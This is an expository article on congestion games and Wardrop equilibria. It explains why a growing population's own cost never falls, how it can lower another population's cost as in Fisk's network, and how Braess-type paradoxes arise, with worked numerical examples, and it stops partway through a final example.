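# How adding players changes equilibrium costs in congestion games, and the Braess-type paradoxes

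## Populations, resources and the cost at equilibrium

A congestion game is a mathematical model of people who share resources that get worse as more people use them. Drivers share roads, programmers share servers, and an internet provider's customers share its bandwidth. Each person picks the option that costs them least, in time, money or connection speed, and the cost of each option depends on how many others pick it.

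In many congestion games, adding users raises the equilibrium costs of some players and at best leaves the rest unaffected. In others, more traffic between two towns can shorten journeys between two other towns, and occasionally it lowers the combined journey time of everyone on the network, including the newcomers.

### The model

Most of the theory concerns nonatomic games, in which each player is negligibly small, like one car on a motorway. Players are therefore measured as a continuous quantity rather than counted individually. *Wardrop Equilibria* (Correa and Stier-Moses, 2010) cites a result that supports this simplification. As the number of players in a finite network game grows, its Nash equilibria (outcomes in which nobody gains by switching alone) converge to the equilibrium of the nonatomic game.

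*Monotonicity of Equilibria in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini, 2023) sets out the model in a general form. Players share a finite set of resources. Each resource $r$ has a cost function $c_r$, where $c_r(x)$ is the cost to each user when a mass $x$ of players uses it. The cost functions are continuous, nonnegative and nondecreasing, so greater use of a resource either raises the cost to each user or leaves it unchanged.

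The players fall into populations. All members of population $h$ have the same strategies available, and a strategy is a set of resources that a player uses together, such as the roads of one route. (Other writers call a population a commodity, an origin-destination pair or a player type.) The demand $\mu^h$ is the total mass of population $h$. If a mass $f^h_s$ of that population chooses strategy $s$, these masses must add up to $\mu^h$, and the load on resource $r$ is the total mass of players using it, from whatever population:

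$$x_r=\sum_h \;\sum_{s\,\ni\, r} f^h_s .$$

The cost of a strategy is the sum of the costs of its resources at the current loads. Each resource's cost depends only on its own total load, not on who uses it or on the traffic on other resources. On real streets, however, a queue on one road often delays traffic on the road that crosses it.

Two common kinds of congestion game are routing games and resource selection games. In a routing game, the resources are the edges of a network. Each population has an origin and a destination, and its strategies are the paths from one to the other. A strategy usually contains several edges, and the paths of different populations may share some of them. In a resource selection game, every strategy is a single resource. Gonczarowski and Tennenholtz (2016), in *A Hydraulic Approach to Equilibria of Resource Selection Games*, give the market for home internet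 as an example. The providers are the resources, and customers who live where the same providers operate form a population. A provider with total bandwidth $b$ and $x$ subscribers has cost $x/b$, which rises as each subscriber's share of the bandwidth shrinks. A game on parallel roads between two towns is of both kinds, because each path is a single road.

### Wardrop equilibrium

Traffic planners needed a rule for predicting which roads drivers would take. Wardrop (1952), in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, suggested that traffic settles down where no driver can shorten a journey by choosing another route. All the routes in use then take the same time, and no unused route is quicker. The idea carries over to every congestion game. A Wardrop equilibrium is a distribution of players in which every strategy in use is the cheapest available to its population. Formally, each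 population has a number $\lambda^h$ such that a strategy $s$ open to it satisfies

$$c_s(x)=\lambda^h \ \text{ if } f^h_s>0, \qquad c_s(x)\ge\lambda^h \ \text{ if } f^h_s=0 .$$

This number is the equilibrium cost of population $h$. Every member incurs it, whichever strategy they have chosen, but populations with different strategies may incur different costs.

A single population can take either of two roads. Road 1 costs each driver $x+1$ when its load is $x$, and road 2 costs $x$. We can find the equilibrium by working back from the cost to the demand, as Wardrop did for parallel routes. If every driver's cost is $t$ and both roads are in use, road 1 has a load of $t-1$ and road 2 a load of $t$, so the demand is $2t-1$. A demand of 5 therefore gives a cost of 3, with a load of 2 on road 1 and 3 on road 2. When the demand is below 1, everybody takes road 2 at a cost equal to the demand,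 because road 1 costs 1 even when empty.

Working backwards becomes hard once routes overlap, since a single road may then have drivers from several populations who pay different totals. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955), in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, found a method that covers these cases as well. They showed that the equilibrium loads are the loads that minimize

$$\Phi(x)=\sum_r \int_0^{x_r} c_r(z)\,dz$$

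among all the loads that the given demands can produce. The quantity $\Phi$ now goes by the name of Beckmann's potential.

A minimum of $\Phi$ is an equilibrium. Moving a small mass $\varepsilon$ of players from strategy $s$ to strategy $s'$ takes that mass off the resources of $s$ and adds it to those of $s'$, so $\Phi$ changes by about $\varepsilon\,(c_{s'}-c_s)$. At a minimum no such move can lower $\Phi$, so no strategy in use costs more than another one open to the same population, which is Wardrop's condition. Conversely, every equilibrium is a minimum, because nondecreasing costs make $\Phi$ convex, and if no small move lowers a convex function, no large one does either. A minimum always exists because $\Phi$ is continuous and the possible loads form a closed and bounded set, so every game of this kind has an equilibrium. In the two-road example with demand 5, the potential $x_1^2/2+x_1+x_2^2/2$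 is smallest at loads of 2 and 3, as before.

The German mathematician Dietrich Braess reached the same convex program in 1968 and connected it with a symmetry in the model. *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*, the English translation by Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005), explains that each driver delays the others as much as they delay him. This no longer holds when both cars and lorries are on the road, and the potential may not exist.

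No player tries to minimize $\Phi$, and it differs from the total cost, which is the sum over populations of demand times equilibrium cost. In the two-road example, the total cost at equilibrium is $5\times 3=15$. Moving a quarter of a unit of traffic from road 2 to road 1 would lower it to 14.875. But the cost to each driver would then be 3.25 on road 1 and only 2.75 on road 2, so some drivers would switch back. Extra demand can never lower the minimum of $\Phi$, because removing the extra players can only reduce the loads. The same is not guaranteed for total cost, because equilibrium does not minimize it.

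### Why the cost is unique when the loads are not

If one set of demands could lead to several equilibria with different costs, it would be unclear what "the cost rises with demand" means. Fortunately the costs are always the same. Let $x$ and $y$ be the loads at two equilibria with the same demands, and freeze every resource cost at its value under $x$. At those frozen costs all players in the first equilibrium are already using their cheapest strategies, so rearranging them into the second cannot reduce their combined bill:

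$$\sum_r c_r(x_r)\,x_r \le \sum_r c_r(x_r)\,y_r .$$

Correa and Stier-Moses credit this way of characterizing an equilibrium to Smith. The same inequality holds with $x$ and $y$ exchanged, and adding the two gives

$$\sum_r \bigl(c_r(x_r)-c_r(y_r)\bigr)(x_r-y_r)\le 0 .$$

Since costs are nondecreasing, no term of this sum is negative, so every term is zero. For each resource, then, either the two loads or the two costs are equal, and equal loads imply equal costs. Strategy costs are therefore also equal, and so are equilibrium costs. Cominetti and colleagues reach the same conclusion through the dual of Beckmann's minimization problem, in which the unknowns are the resource costs. For resource selection games, Gonczarowski and Tennenholtz prove it even for discontinuous cost functions.

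The loads can still vary between equilibria. If two parallel roads each take ten minutes whatever the traffic, every split between them is an equilibrium in which everybody takes ten minutes. Strictly increasing cost functions rule this out and make the loads unique. Gonczarowski and Tennenholtz show that resource selection games need only a weaker condition, that no two resources have flat stretches at the same cost. Even when the loads are unique, the mix of populations on a given road may not be, because two populations that both use a pair of equally costly roads can swap equal amounts of traffic between those roads without changing either load.

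The equilibrium cost of each population is thus a function of the demands, $\lambda^h(\mu)$. Hall (1978), in *Properties of the Equilibrium State in Transportation Networks*, proved that under fairly weak conditions this function is continuous, so a small change in demand never makes the cost jump. The function can still have kinks. In the two-road example, the cost rises one for one with demand until demand reaches 1, when road 1 comes into use, and then rises half as fast.

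### Four quantities that respond to demand

When one population grows while the other demands, the cost functions and the available strategies stay the same, its own cost may change, as may another population's cost, the load on a particular resource, and the total cost. We can follow all four quantities in a three-road example from Cominetti and colleagues. Roads 1, 2 and 3 cost $x+1$, $x$ and $x+2$. Population α may use roads 1 and 2, and population β may use roads 2 and 3. The equilibria for four pairs of demands are as follows.

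| Demand of α | Demand of β | Loads on roads 1, 2, 3 | Cost to α | Cost to β | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| 6 | 3 | 3, 4, 2 | 4 | 4 | 36 |
| 1 | 6 | 1, 4, 2 | 2 | 4 | 26 |
| 2 | 6 | 2, 4, 2 | 3 | 4 | 30 |

When α grows from 3 to 6 while β stays at 3, α's drivers push β's from road 2 towards road 3, and costs rise for both populations. When α grows from 1 to 2 while β stays at 6, road 2 is so busy that all of α stays on road 1, and β is unaffected. The change in α's cost is the own effect of its growth, and the change in β's cost is the cross effect.

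The own effect is never negative in a congestion game of this kind, as Hall proved for road networks. The cross effect is positive in the first comparison and zero in the second. It cannot be negative when every strategy is a single resource, but it can be negative on a network, as Fisk (1979) found in *More paradoxes in the equilibrium assignment problem*.

The load on a road can fall as demand grows, even with only one population and therefore no cross effect. In the four-node network that Braess studied, one link has a load of 2 when the total traffic is 6 and none when it is 20. A drop in traffic on one road therefore does not mean that fewer people are travelling or that anyone's journey has become quicker.

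The total cost combines the own effect and the cross effects. If population $h$ grows by $\Delta$ and equilibrium costs go from $\lambda$ to $\hat\lambda$, the total changes by

$$\Delta\,\hat\lambda^h+\mu^h\bigl(\hat\lambda^h-\lambda^h\bigr)+\sum_{k\ne h}\mu^k\bigl(\hat\lambda^k-\lambda^k\bigr).$$

The first term is the newcomers' own cost, and the second is the extra cost to the existing members of their population. Neither can be negative, so the total can fall only if the combined cost to the other populations falls by more than the sum of these two terms. This requires a negative cross effect on a large enough population. Fisk also found examples in which the total falls. With a single population, there are no other populations whose costs could fall, so the total cannot fall.

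### Adding players, cheaper resources and new options

Three easily confused interventions are called traffic paradoxes. Adding players raises a demand $\mu^h$. Improving a resource, for instance by widening a road, lowers a cost function $c_r$. Opening a new option gives some population an additional strategy.

In the two-road example with demand 5, where everyone's cost is 3, all three changes have the expected effect. Two more units of demand raise the cost to 4. With demand still at 5, reducing the cost of road 1 from $x+1$ to $x$ lowers everyone's cost to 2.5, and opening a third road with cost $x+2$ lowers it to about 2.67. In Braess's paradox, a new option has the opposite effect. With traffic held at 6, one additional link raises every driver's travel time from 83 to 92. The link only changes the routes of existing drivers, so the paradox is distinct from the familiar complaint that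 new roads attract new traffic.

Building a road and improving one are closely related, since a missing road can be treated as one with a prohibitive cost that construction lowers. Letting a population use existing resources in a new combination, such as admitting α to road 3 in the table, is different because it changes no cost function. Changes in demand also need their own analysis, and *On some traffic equilibrium theory paradoxes* (Dafermos and Nagurney, 1984) studies them separately from the addition of routes.

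### Origins

The economist Arthur Pigou introduced the two-road problem in 1920. He described how carts would spread over two roads until the trouble of driving was equal on both, and how a well-chosen tax on one road could improve on that outcome. McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, argues that Pigou was writing about industries with diminishing returns, and that he dropped the roads from later editions after Frank Knight showed in 1924 that they did not prove his point. Wardrop presented his equilibrium condition to a meeting of road engineers in January 1952. Nagurney (2003), in *Influence of Beckmann, McGuire, and Winsten’s Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, regards the 1956 book by Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten as the first rigorous formulation of that condition. Braess's paper on new roads followed in 1968. Hall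 proved in 1978 that a population's growth never lowers its own cost, and Fisk showed in 1979 that it can lower another population's cost.

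## Why a population's own cost never falls when it grows

By Hall's theorem, a population's equilibrium cost never falls when that population alone grows. This is not obvious, because the newcomers push other players onto different resources, which might lower the growing population's cost by more than the newcomers raise it. Cominetti and colleagues give a modern proof that uses Beckmann's potential $\Phi$ and also constrains what can happen when several demands change at once.

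### The minimum potential as a function of demand

Let $V(\mu)$ be the smallest value of $\Phi$ over the loads that the demands $\mu$ can produce. In the two-road example, a population of size $D$ gives $V=D^2/2$ up to $D=1$ and $V=D^2/4+D/2-1/4$ beyond it. At $D=5$ the slope of $V$ is 3, which is the equilibrium cost. The total cost rises faster there, by 5.5 per unit of demand, because newcomers also slow the drivers already on the roads.

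The slope of $V$ equals the equilibrium cost in every game of this kind. To see why, take two demand vectors $\mu$ and $\nu$ with equilibrium loads $x$ and $y$, and freeze each resource's cost at its value under $x$. At those frozen costs, members of population $h$ pay $\lambda^h(\mu)$ in the first equilibrium, and no strategy open to them costs less, so they pay at least as much each in the second. The difference between the two combined bills therefore satisfies

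$$\sum_r c_r(x_r)(y_r-x_r)\;\ge\;\sum_h \lambda^h(\mu)\,(\nu^h-\mu^h).$$

Because $\Phi$ is convex, $\Phi(y)-\Phi(x)$ is at least as large as the left-hand side. Hence

$$V(\nu)\;\ge\;V(\mu)+\sum_h\lambda^h(\mu)\,(\nu^h-\mu^h).$$

As a function of $\nu$, the right-hand side is a plane that touches $V$ at $\mu$. Since $V$ lies on or above such a plane at every point, it is convex. Exchanging $\mu$ and $\nu$ gives an upper bound to go with the lower one:

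$$\sum_h\lambda^h(\mu)(\nu^h-\mu^h)\;\le\;V(\nu)-V(\mu)\;\le\;\sum_h\lambda^h(\nu)(\nu^h-\mu^h).$$

Because equilibrium costs are continuous, the two bounds converge as $\nu$ approaches $\mu$, and the gradient of $V$ at $\mu$ is the vector of equilibrium costs $\lambda(\mu)$. Cominetti and colleagues derive the gradient without assuming continuity. They show that $\lambda(\mu)$ is the only solution to a dual of Beckmann's problem, so $V$ has only one tangent plane at each point. A convex function with this property has a continuous gradient, so their argument also proves that the costs are continuous.

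Comparing the outer two expressions in the double bound gives the monotonicity inequality:

$$\sum_h\bigl(\lambda^h(\nu)-\lambda^h(\mu)\bigr)\bigl(\nu^h-\mu^h\bigr)\;\ge\;0 .$$

In the three-road example, suppose the demands of α and β change from 3 and 3 to 1 and 6. The cost to α falls from 3 to 2 and the cost to β rises from 3 to 4, so the sum is $(-2)(-1)+(3)(1)=5$.

Hall's theorem is the case in which only population $h$ changes size. Every other term of the sum is then zero, so the cost to $h$ must move in the same direction as its demand or stay the same.

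It can stay where it is if the extra players find resources whose cost does not respond to use. When all cost functions are strictly increasing, it has to rise. Adding the frozen-cost inequality to its mirror image gives a sharper bound:

$$\sum_h\bigl(\lambda^h(\nu)-\lambda^h(\mu)\bigr)\bigl(\nu^h-\mu^h\bigr)\;\ge\;\sum_r\bigl(c_r(y_r)-c_r(x_r)\bigr)(y_r-x_r).$$

If only $h$ grew and its cost did not change, the left-hand side would be zero, so no load could have changed. All resource costs and the total cost would then be the same as before. But the total would also have to rise, since each newcomer adds a positive cost and nobody else's cost falls, which is a contradiction.

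### When several demands change

If several populations grow while the rest keep their size, the costs of the growing populations cannot all fall, because every nonzero term of the sum would be negative. Some of these costs may fall if others rise enough. For instance, if two populations grow by equal amounts, the sum of their costs cannot fall.

The inequality also applies when people move from one population to another, as when commuters take jobs in a different town. If a mass $\Delta$ leaves β and joins α, the cost difference $\lambda^\alpha-\lambda^\beta$ cannot fall, although both costs may rise or both may fall.

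Now let every demand grow by the same proportion, so that $\nu=(1+\varepsilon)\mu$. The inequality becomes

$$\varepsilon\sum_h\mu^h\bigl(\lambda^h(\nu)-\lambda^h(\mu)\bigr)\ge 0 ,$$

and the average cost per player cannot fall. Total cost therefore rises at least in proportion to demand, as Takalloo and Kwon (2020), in *Sensitivity of Wardrop Equilibria*, show from an inequality they credit to Dafermos and Nagurney. It follows that growth can lower the total cost only if some populations grow faster than others.

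If the cost functions are polynomials of degree at most $p$ with nonnegative coefficients, total cost rises by a factor of at most $(1+\varepsilon)^{p+1}$. A single road with cost $x^p$ reaches this upper limit, and constant costs reach the lower one.

These limits apply to total cost, and the effects on individual populations can be very uneven. In one of Takalloo and Kwon's examples, a population of size 1 has a cost of 1 and a population of size 10 has a cost of 100. When both grow by 10%, some of the larger population moves onto the smaller one's road. The smaller population's cost doubles to 2, while the larger one's rises only to 101. Total cost rises about 11%, from 1,001 to 1,113.2. In a network studied by Fisk, one population's cost even falls when all demands double.

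### Cross effects are symmetric

Since equilibrium costs are the first derivatives of $V$, own and cross effects are its second derivatives. Where $V$ is smooth enough to have them, the order of differentiation does not matter:

$$\frac{\partial\lambda^g}{\partial\mu^h}=\frac{\partial^2V}{\partial\mu^g\,\partial\mu^h}=\frac{\partial\lambda^h}{\partial\mu^g}.$$

An extra driver from α thus adds as much to the cost of each β driver as an extra driver from β adds to the cost of each α driver, whatever the sizes of the two populations. So if α drivers benefit when β grows, β drivers also benefit when α grows. This assumes that a resource's cost depends only on its own total load. Without that assumption, there may be no potential function.

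Because $V$ is convex, the square of a cross effect cannot exceed the product of the two populations' own effects. A population whose growth barely affects its own cost can therefore have a large effect on another population's cost only if the other population's own effect is large.

Symmetry also helps to explain when total cost can fall. For each unit by which population $h$ grows, total cost changes at the rate

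$$\lambda^h+\sum_g\mu^g\frac{\partial\lambda^g}{\partial\mu^h}=\lambda^h+\sum_g\mu^g\frac{\partial\lambda^h}{\partial\mu^g}.$$

The last sum is the rate at which the cost to $h$ would change if all demands grew in proportion. A small increase in $h$ therefore lowers the total cost exactly when the cost to $h$ would fall by more than 1% for each 1% of growth in all demands.

### Two formulas for affine costs

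The signs and sizes of cross effects depend on where the traffic goes. Suppose that each resource has an affine cost $a_r x+b_r$. Its slope $a_r$ is positive, and its fixed cost $b_r$ is what a user would pay if the resource were otherwise empty. Consider a range of demands over which the set of cheapest strategies stays the same for every population. Within it, let

$$u^g_r=\frac{\partial x_r}{\partial\mu^g}$$

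be the load response of resource $r$ to population $g$, meaning the change in load per unit of growth in $g$. It counts the newcomers and everyone who reroutes because of them, so it can be negative.

When $g$ grows by one unit, the total flow on its lowest-cost strategies increases by one unit, and other populations only shift flow among their own lowest-cost strategies. Suppose that the resources have any costs $p_r$ at which all these strategies still tie within each population. Shifting flow among tied strategies doesn't change the total cost, so the total rises only by the common cost of $g$'s strategies. This change in the total, $\sum_r p_r u^g_r$, is therefore the cost to $g$ when the resources have costs $p_r$.

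Now let $h$ grow by a small amount $\delta$. The cost of each resource changes by $\delta a_r u^h_r$, and the cheapest strategies tie both before and after. Taking the difference between the cost to $g$ at the new prices and at the old ones gives the first formula:

$$\frac{\partial\lambda^g}{\partial\mu^h}=\sum_r a_r\,u^g_r\,u^h_r .$$

Exchanging $g$ and $h$ leaves the sum unchanged, so the effects are symmetric. When $g$ and $h$ are the same population, every term is a slope times a square, so the own effect cannot be negative. A cross effect can be negative only if the load on some resource rises when one population grows and falls when the other grows.

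For the second formula, keep all demands fixed and raise the fixed cost $b_r$ of one resource by $\delta$. The direct price rise adds $\delta u^g_r$ to the cost to $g$. Players also reroute, which changes each load by some amount $\Delta x_s$ and adds $\sum_s a_s u^g_s\,\Delta x_s$. But the numbers $a_s u^g_s$ are the price changes that growth in $g$ would cause, and those changes preserve the ties between cheapest strategies. Reshuffling players among tied strategies costs nothing, so the second contribution is zero and

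$$\frac{\partial\lambda^g}{\partial b_r}=u^g_r=\frac{\partial x_r}{\partial\mu^g}.$$

The effect of a resource's fixed cost on a population's cost equals the effect of that population's size on the resource's load. Chen, Wang and Yu (2026), in *A Combinatorial Characterization of Immunity to the Strong Braess Paradox*, derive a more general expression that covers simultaneous changes in costs and demands. Their expression also applies to curved cost functions, with $a_r$ replaced by the slope at the current load.

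We can check both formulas on an example from their paper. Resources $a$ and $b$ cost $x+2$ each, and resource $c$ costs $x+6.5$. Population 1 can use either $a$ and $b$ together or $c$. Population 2 has to use $a$, and population 3 has to use $b$. Each population has a demand of 1. At equilibrium, half of population 1 uses $a$ and $b$ and the other half uses $c$, so the three populations have costs of 7, 3.5 and 3.5. Adding one unit to each population in turn has the following effects.

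| Population that grows | Load on $a$ | Load on $b$ | Load on $c$ | Cost to 1 | Cost to 2 | Cost to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1/3 | +1/3 | +2/3 | +2/3 | +1/3 | +1/3 |
| 2 | +2/3 | −1/3 | +1/3 | +1/3 | +2/3 | −1/3 |
| 3 | −1/3 | +2/3 | +1/3 | +1/3 | −1/3 | +2/3 |

Growth in population 2 makes $a$ dearer, so some of population 1 moves to $c$ and leaves $b$ as well, to the benefit of population 3. All slopes here are 1, so the first formula gives the cross effect between populations 2 and 3 as the product of their load responses, summed over the resources:

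$$\tfrac23\cdot\bigl(-\tfrac13\bigr)+\bigl(-\tfrac13\bigr)\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13=-\tfrac13 .$$

According to the second formula, the left half of the table also gives the effects of the fixed costs. If the fixed cost of $a$ falls by 0.3, population 1 gains 0.1 and population 2 gains 0.2, but population 3 loses 0.1. This matches the direct calculation by Chen and colleagues. Population 3 loses because the lower fixed cost of $a$ leads more of population 1 to use the combination of $a$ and $b$, and population 3 has to share $b$ with them.

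### Falling loads and Braess's paradox

Population 3's loss is an example of a strong Braess paradox, in which an improvement raises some population's equilibrium cost. The second formula connects this loss to the minus sign in the column for the load on $a$. A small cut in a resource's fixed cost harms a population if and only if the resource loses load when that population grows. Lowering the slope $a_r$, for instance by widening a road, has an effect of the same sign because it also lowers the resource's cost at its current load.

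The same relation holds when there is only one population. The link in Braess's network that carries less traffic as demand rises also slows everyone down if it becomes slightly faster. The first effect comes from changing demand on fixed roads and the second from changing a road under fixed demand, but in this model the same number measures both.

The equality holds only for changes small enough to keep the same strategies cheapest. A large improvement may make other strategies cheapest and so help the population that a small one would harm. If a resource belongs to none of the cheapest strategies, its load response is zero and a small change in its cost affects nobody.

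### Kinks

The set of lowest-cost strategies changes at some demands, which may be hard to predict. Hall used simple examples to show that loads and costs may not be differentiable there, and that equilibrium costs are in general neither convex nor concave in demand.

Verbree and Cherukuri (2023), in *Wardrop equilibrium and Braess's paradox for varying demand*, show that for one population with affine costs, the equilibrium cost is a piecewise linear function of demand, with finitely many pieces, and no set of lowest-cost strategies occurs on more than one piece. In one of their examples, two routes each combine a road whose cost equals its traffic $x$ with a road whose cost is always 1, and a zero-cost link lets drivers take both of the roads with cost $x$. Each driver's cost is $2D$ until demand $D$ reaches 1, stays at 2 while traffic leaves the link between $D=1$ and $D=2$, and is $1+D/2$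 after that. The slope falls from 2 to 0 and then rises to 1/2, so the cost curve is neither convex nor concave. Verbree and Cherukuri prove that if the slope increases at any kink, the network is subject to Braess's paradox.

Just to the right of a kink, the extra traffic has its own equilibrium. Strategies already in use may gain or lose players, empty strategies tied for the lowest cost can only gain them, and higher-cost strategies stay empty. The players shift so that the costs of the strategies that remain in use rise at the same rate. In the two-road example, road 1 is still empty at the kink, and the next bit of traffic splits equally between the two roads. If demand shrinks instead, road 1 has no traffic to lose, so all the reduction comes from road 2 and the cost falls twice as fast as it would have risen.

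Traffic engineers usually rule out such ties before they calculate derivatives. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) assumes a non-degenerate equilibrium, in which small changes don't alter the set of used paths, and derives sensitivities from the equations that hold on those paths. Other researchers have studied directional derivatives, which describe the response to a small change in one chosen direction. According to *A sensitivity analysis for the price of anarchy in non-atomic congestion games* (2020), Patriksson established in 2004 when loads and costs have directional derivatives, provided the cost functions are differentiable. Later work by Patriksson and Josefsson showed that costs can have directional derivatives where loads do not.

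Cross effects need not be symmetric at a kink. In the three-road example, let α have a demand of 3 and β a demand of 6. All of α uses road 1, β divides between roads 2 and 3, and every driver has a cost of 4. If α grows slightly, some of its drivers move to road 2, and β's cost rises by a third of the increase in demand. If β grows slightly, roads 2 and 3 cost more than road 1. β cannot use road 1 and α has no reason to leave it, so α's cost does not change.

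The kinks don't affect the monotonicity inequality, because its proof compares two equilibria directly and needs no derivatives. Chen and colleagues show how to extend arguments that do rely on the response formulas to cases with kinks. For piecewise-affine cost functions, they gradually change one set of costs and demands into another and find that the equilibrium costs change continuously, with only finitely many kinks. If the formulas imply that a population's cost does not rise on any smooth stretch between kinks, it does not rise over the whole change. They extend this conclusion to all continuous nondecreasing cost functions by approximating them with piecewise-affine ones.

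## How one population's growth can lower another's cost

Fisk's example of a negative cross effect has three towns, a, b and c, with one-way roads from a to b, from b to c, and directly from a to c. At load $x$, roads ab and bc each cost $x$, and road ac costs $x+90$. One population travels from a to b and can use only road ab. A second travels from b to c and can use only road bc. The third travels from a to c and can take either road ac or roads ab and bc.

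### Before and after

Cominetti and colleagues work through the example with 1 traveller from a to b, 20 from a to c and 100 from b to c. Suppose that $y$ of the 20 go through b. The loads are then $1+y$ on road ab, $100+y$ on road bc and $20-y$ on road ac, and the two routes from a to c cost the same when

$$(1+y)+(100+y)=(20-y)+90 .$$

This gives $y=3$. If the demand from a to b rises to 4, the first term becomes $4+y$ and the solution falls to $y=2$.

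| Population | Demand | Cost to each | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| a to b | 1 → 4 | 4 → 6 | 4 → 24 |
| a to c | 20 → 20 | 107 → 108 | 2,140 → 2,160 |
| b to c | 100 → 100 | 103 → 102 | 10,300 → 10,200 |
| All | 121 → 124 | | 12,444 → 12,384 |

Three more people are travelling, the b-to-c travellers have a quicker journey, and the total cost is 60 lower.

The b-to-c travellers share no road with the newcomers, but they gain because the newcomers displace some of the a-to-c travellers. If nobody changed route, the three newcomers would raise the cost of road ab to 7 and the cost of going through b to 110, while the direct road would still cost 107. Some a-to-c travellers therefore switch to the direct road, leaving both ab and bc. The newcomers more than replace them on ab, but nobody replaces them on bc, so the cost of bc falls.

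Roads ab and bc are complements, in the economic sense, for the a-to-c travellers, who have no use for one without the other. When one of two complements becomes more expensive, people want less of both. The same thing can happen with computing jobs. Suppose some jobs use both a shared processor and a shared disk, but can run on a separate machine instead. If more processor-only jobs arrive, some of the jobs that use both move to the separate machine, and disk-only jobs finish sooner.

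### How large the effect is

With general demands, the number of a-to-c travellers who go through b is

$$y=\frac{90+\mu^{ac}-\mu^{ab}-\mu^{bc}}{3},$$

provided that this lies between 0 and $\mu^{ac}$. The equilibrium costs are then

$$\lambda^{ab}=\frac{90+2\mu^{ab}+\mu^{ac}-\mu^{bc}}{3},\qquad \lambda^{ac}=\frac{180+\mu^{ab}+2\mu^{ac}+\mu^{bc}}{3},\qquad \lambda^{bc}=\frac{90-\mu^{ab}+\mu^{ac}+2\mu^{bc}}{3}.$$

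The coefficients of the demands are the own and cross effects. Each own effect is 2/3, the cross effect between the a-to-b and b-to-c populations is −1/3, and the other cross effects are 1/3. The three-resource example from Chen and colleagues has the same effects because the two games have the same strategy sets and slopes. Their fixed costs differ, but these affect only how many people take each route.

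To see where the −1/3 comes from, let the slopes of roads ab, bc and ac be $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, with sum $S$. One more a-to-b traveller makes the route through b dearer by $a_1$. Each unit of traffic that switches to the direct road closes the gap between the two routes by $S$, so $a_1/S$ units switch. Their departure lowers the cost of road bc by $a_1a_2/S$. The response formula agrees. Growth from a to b changes the loads on roads ab, bc and ac by $1-a_1/S$, $-a_1/S$ and $a_1/S$, and growth from b to c changes them by $-a_2/S$, $1-a_2/S$ and $a_2/S$. Multiplying slopes and load responses gives

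$$a_1\Bigl(1-\frac{a_1}{S}\Bigr)\Bigl(-\frac{a_2}{S}\Bigr)+a_2\Bigl(-\frac{a_1}{S}\Bigr)\Bigl(1-\frac{a_2}{S}\Bigr)+a_3\,\frac{a_1}{S}\,\frac{a_2}{S}=-\frac{a_1a_2}{S}.$$

With all slopes equal to 1, this is −1/3. The effect disappears if the cost of road ab or road bc does not depend on traffic, and it is strongest when extra traffic does not slow the direct road. Then the a-to-c cost cannot change while both routes are in use. Since the costs of roads ab and bc must add up to it, the b-to-c cost falls by exactly as much as the a-to-b cost rises.

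### How long it lasts

The formulas hold only while the a-to-c travellers use both routes, which requires

$$90-2\mu^{ac}<\mu^{ab}+\mu^{bc}<90+\mu^{ac}.$$

All a-to-c travellers go through b below this range and take the direct road above it. In both cases, adding a few a-to-b travellers doesn't change anyone's route. The range is $3\mu^{ac}$ wide, so the effect occurs only in a narrow band of demands when there are few a-to-c travellers.

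With 20 travellers from a to c and 100 from b to c, growth from a to b has the following results.

| Demand from a to b | a-to-c travellers going through b | Cost from a to b | Cost from a to c | Cost from b to c | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 106.67 | 103.33 | 12,466.67 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 108 | 102 | 12,384 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 110 | 100 | 12,300 |
| 16 | 0 | 16 | 110 | 100 | 12,456 |
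| 20 | 0 | 20 | 110 | 100 | 12,600 |

The b-to-c cost stops falling once it reaches 100, because by then no a-to-c travellers are left on road bc. So b-to-c travellers can gain at most the delay that a-to-c travellers were causing them, which here is about 3% of their journey. The total cost is lowest when 10 people travel from a to b, and with 16 it is still slightly lower than with none.

### Why the total can fall

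When the a-to-b demand rises from 1 to 4, the three new travellers incur a combined cost of 18, the existing a-to-b traveller's cost rises by 2, and the a-to-c travellers' combined cost rises by 20. These changes add 40 to the total cost, but the cost to each of the 100 b-to-c travellers falls by 1, so the total falls by 60.

If a central planner assigned everyone to routes to minimize total cost, that total would never fall as demand grew. Removing the newcomers from the planner's best assignment would leave no road busier, so the minimum total for the smaller population can be no higher. The equilibrium total can therefore fall only if it was originally above the planner's minimum, and by no more than the difference.

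In Fisk's network, waste arises because some a-to-c travellers go through b without taking account of the delay they cause to 100 other people. A planner would send all 20 a-to-c travellers by the direct road, for a total cost of 12,201 before the growth and 12,216 after it. The equilibrium totals are higher by 243 and 168, so the newcomers add 15 to the lowest achievable cost but reduce the waste by 75. Without any newcomers, a toll equivalent to 9 units of cost on road ab would have removed all the waste, because the route through b would then have cost as much as the direct road even with all 20 travellers on the direct road. The toll would make the a-to-c travellers worse off, as the newcomers do.

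From the formulas for the three costs, a small increase in the a-to-b demand lowers the total cost exactly when

$$\mu^{bc}>45+2\mu^{ab}+\mu^{ac}.$$

With 1 traveller from a to b and 20 from a to c, this means more than 67 travellers from b to c, and the displacement stops at 109. The group that benefits must be large compared with the group that grows. If three more people travelled from b to c instead, the a-to-b cost would fall from 4 to 3, but only one person would benefit, and the total would rise to 12,978. Adding travellers from a to c never lowers the total, because it raises everyone's cost.

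The fall in Fisk's example is under half a percent, but the fall can be far larger. *Matroids are Immune to Braess Paradox* (Fujishige, Goemans and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with the same pattern of routes as Fisk's. One unit of traffic can take either a direct road, which always costs 2, or a route made up of two roads. The cost of the first road equals its load. The second road costs nothing up to a load of $M$, and each unit above that adds 1 to its cost. A population of size $M$ has to use the second road. When these are the only travellers, the single unit takes the two-road route and has a cost of 1 on each road. This raises the load on the second road to $M+1$, so the other $M$ travellers also have a cost of 1 each, and the total cost is $M+2$.

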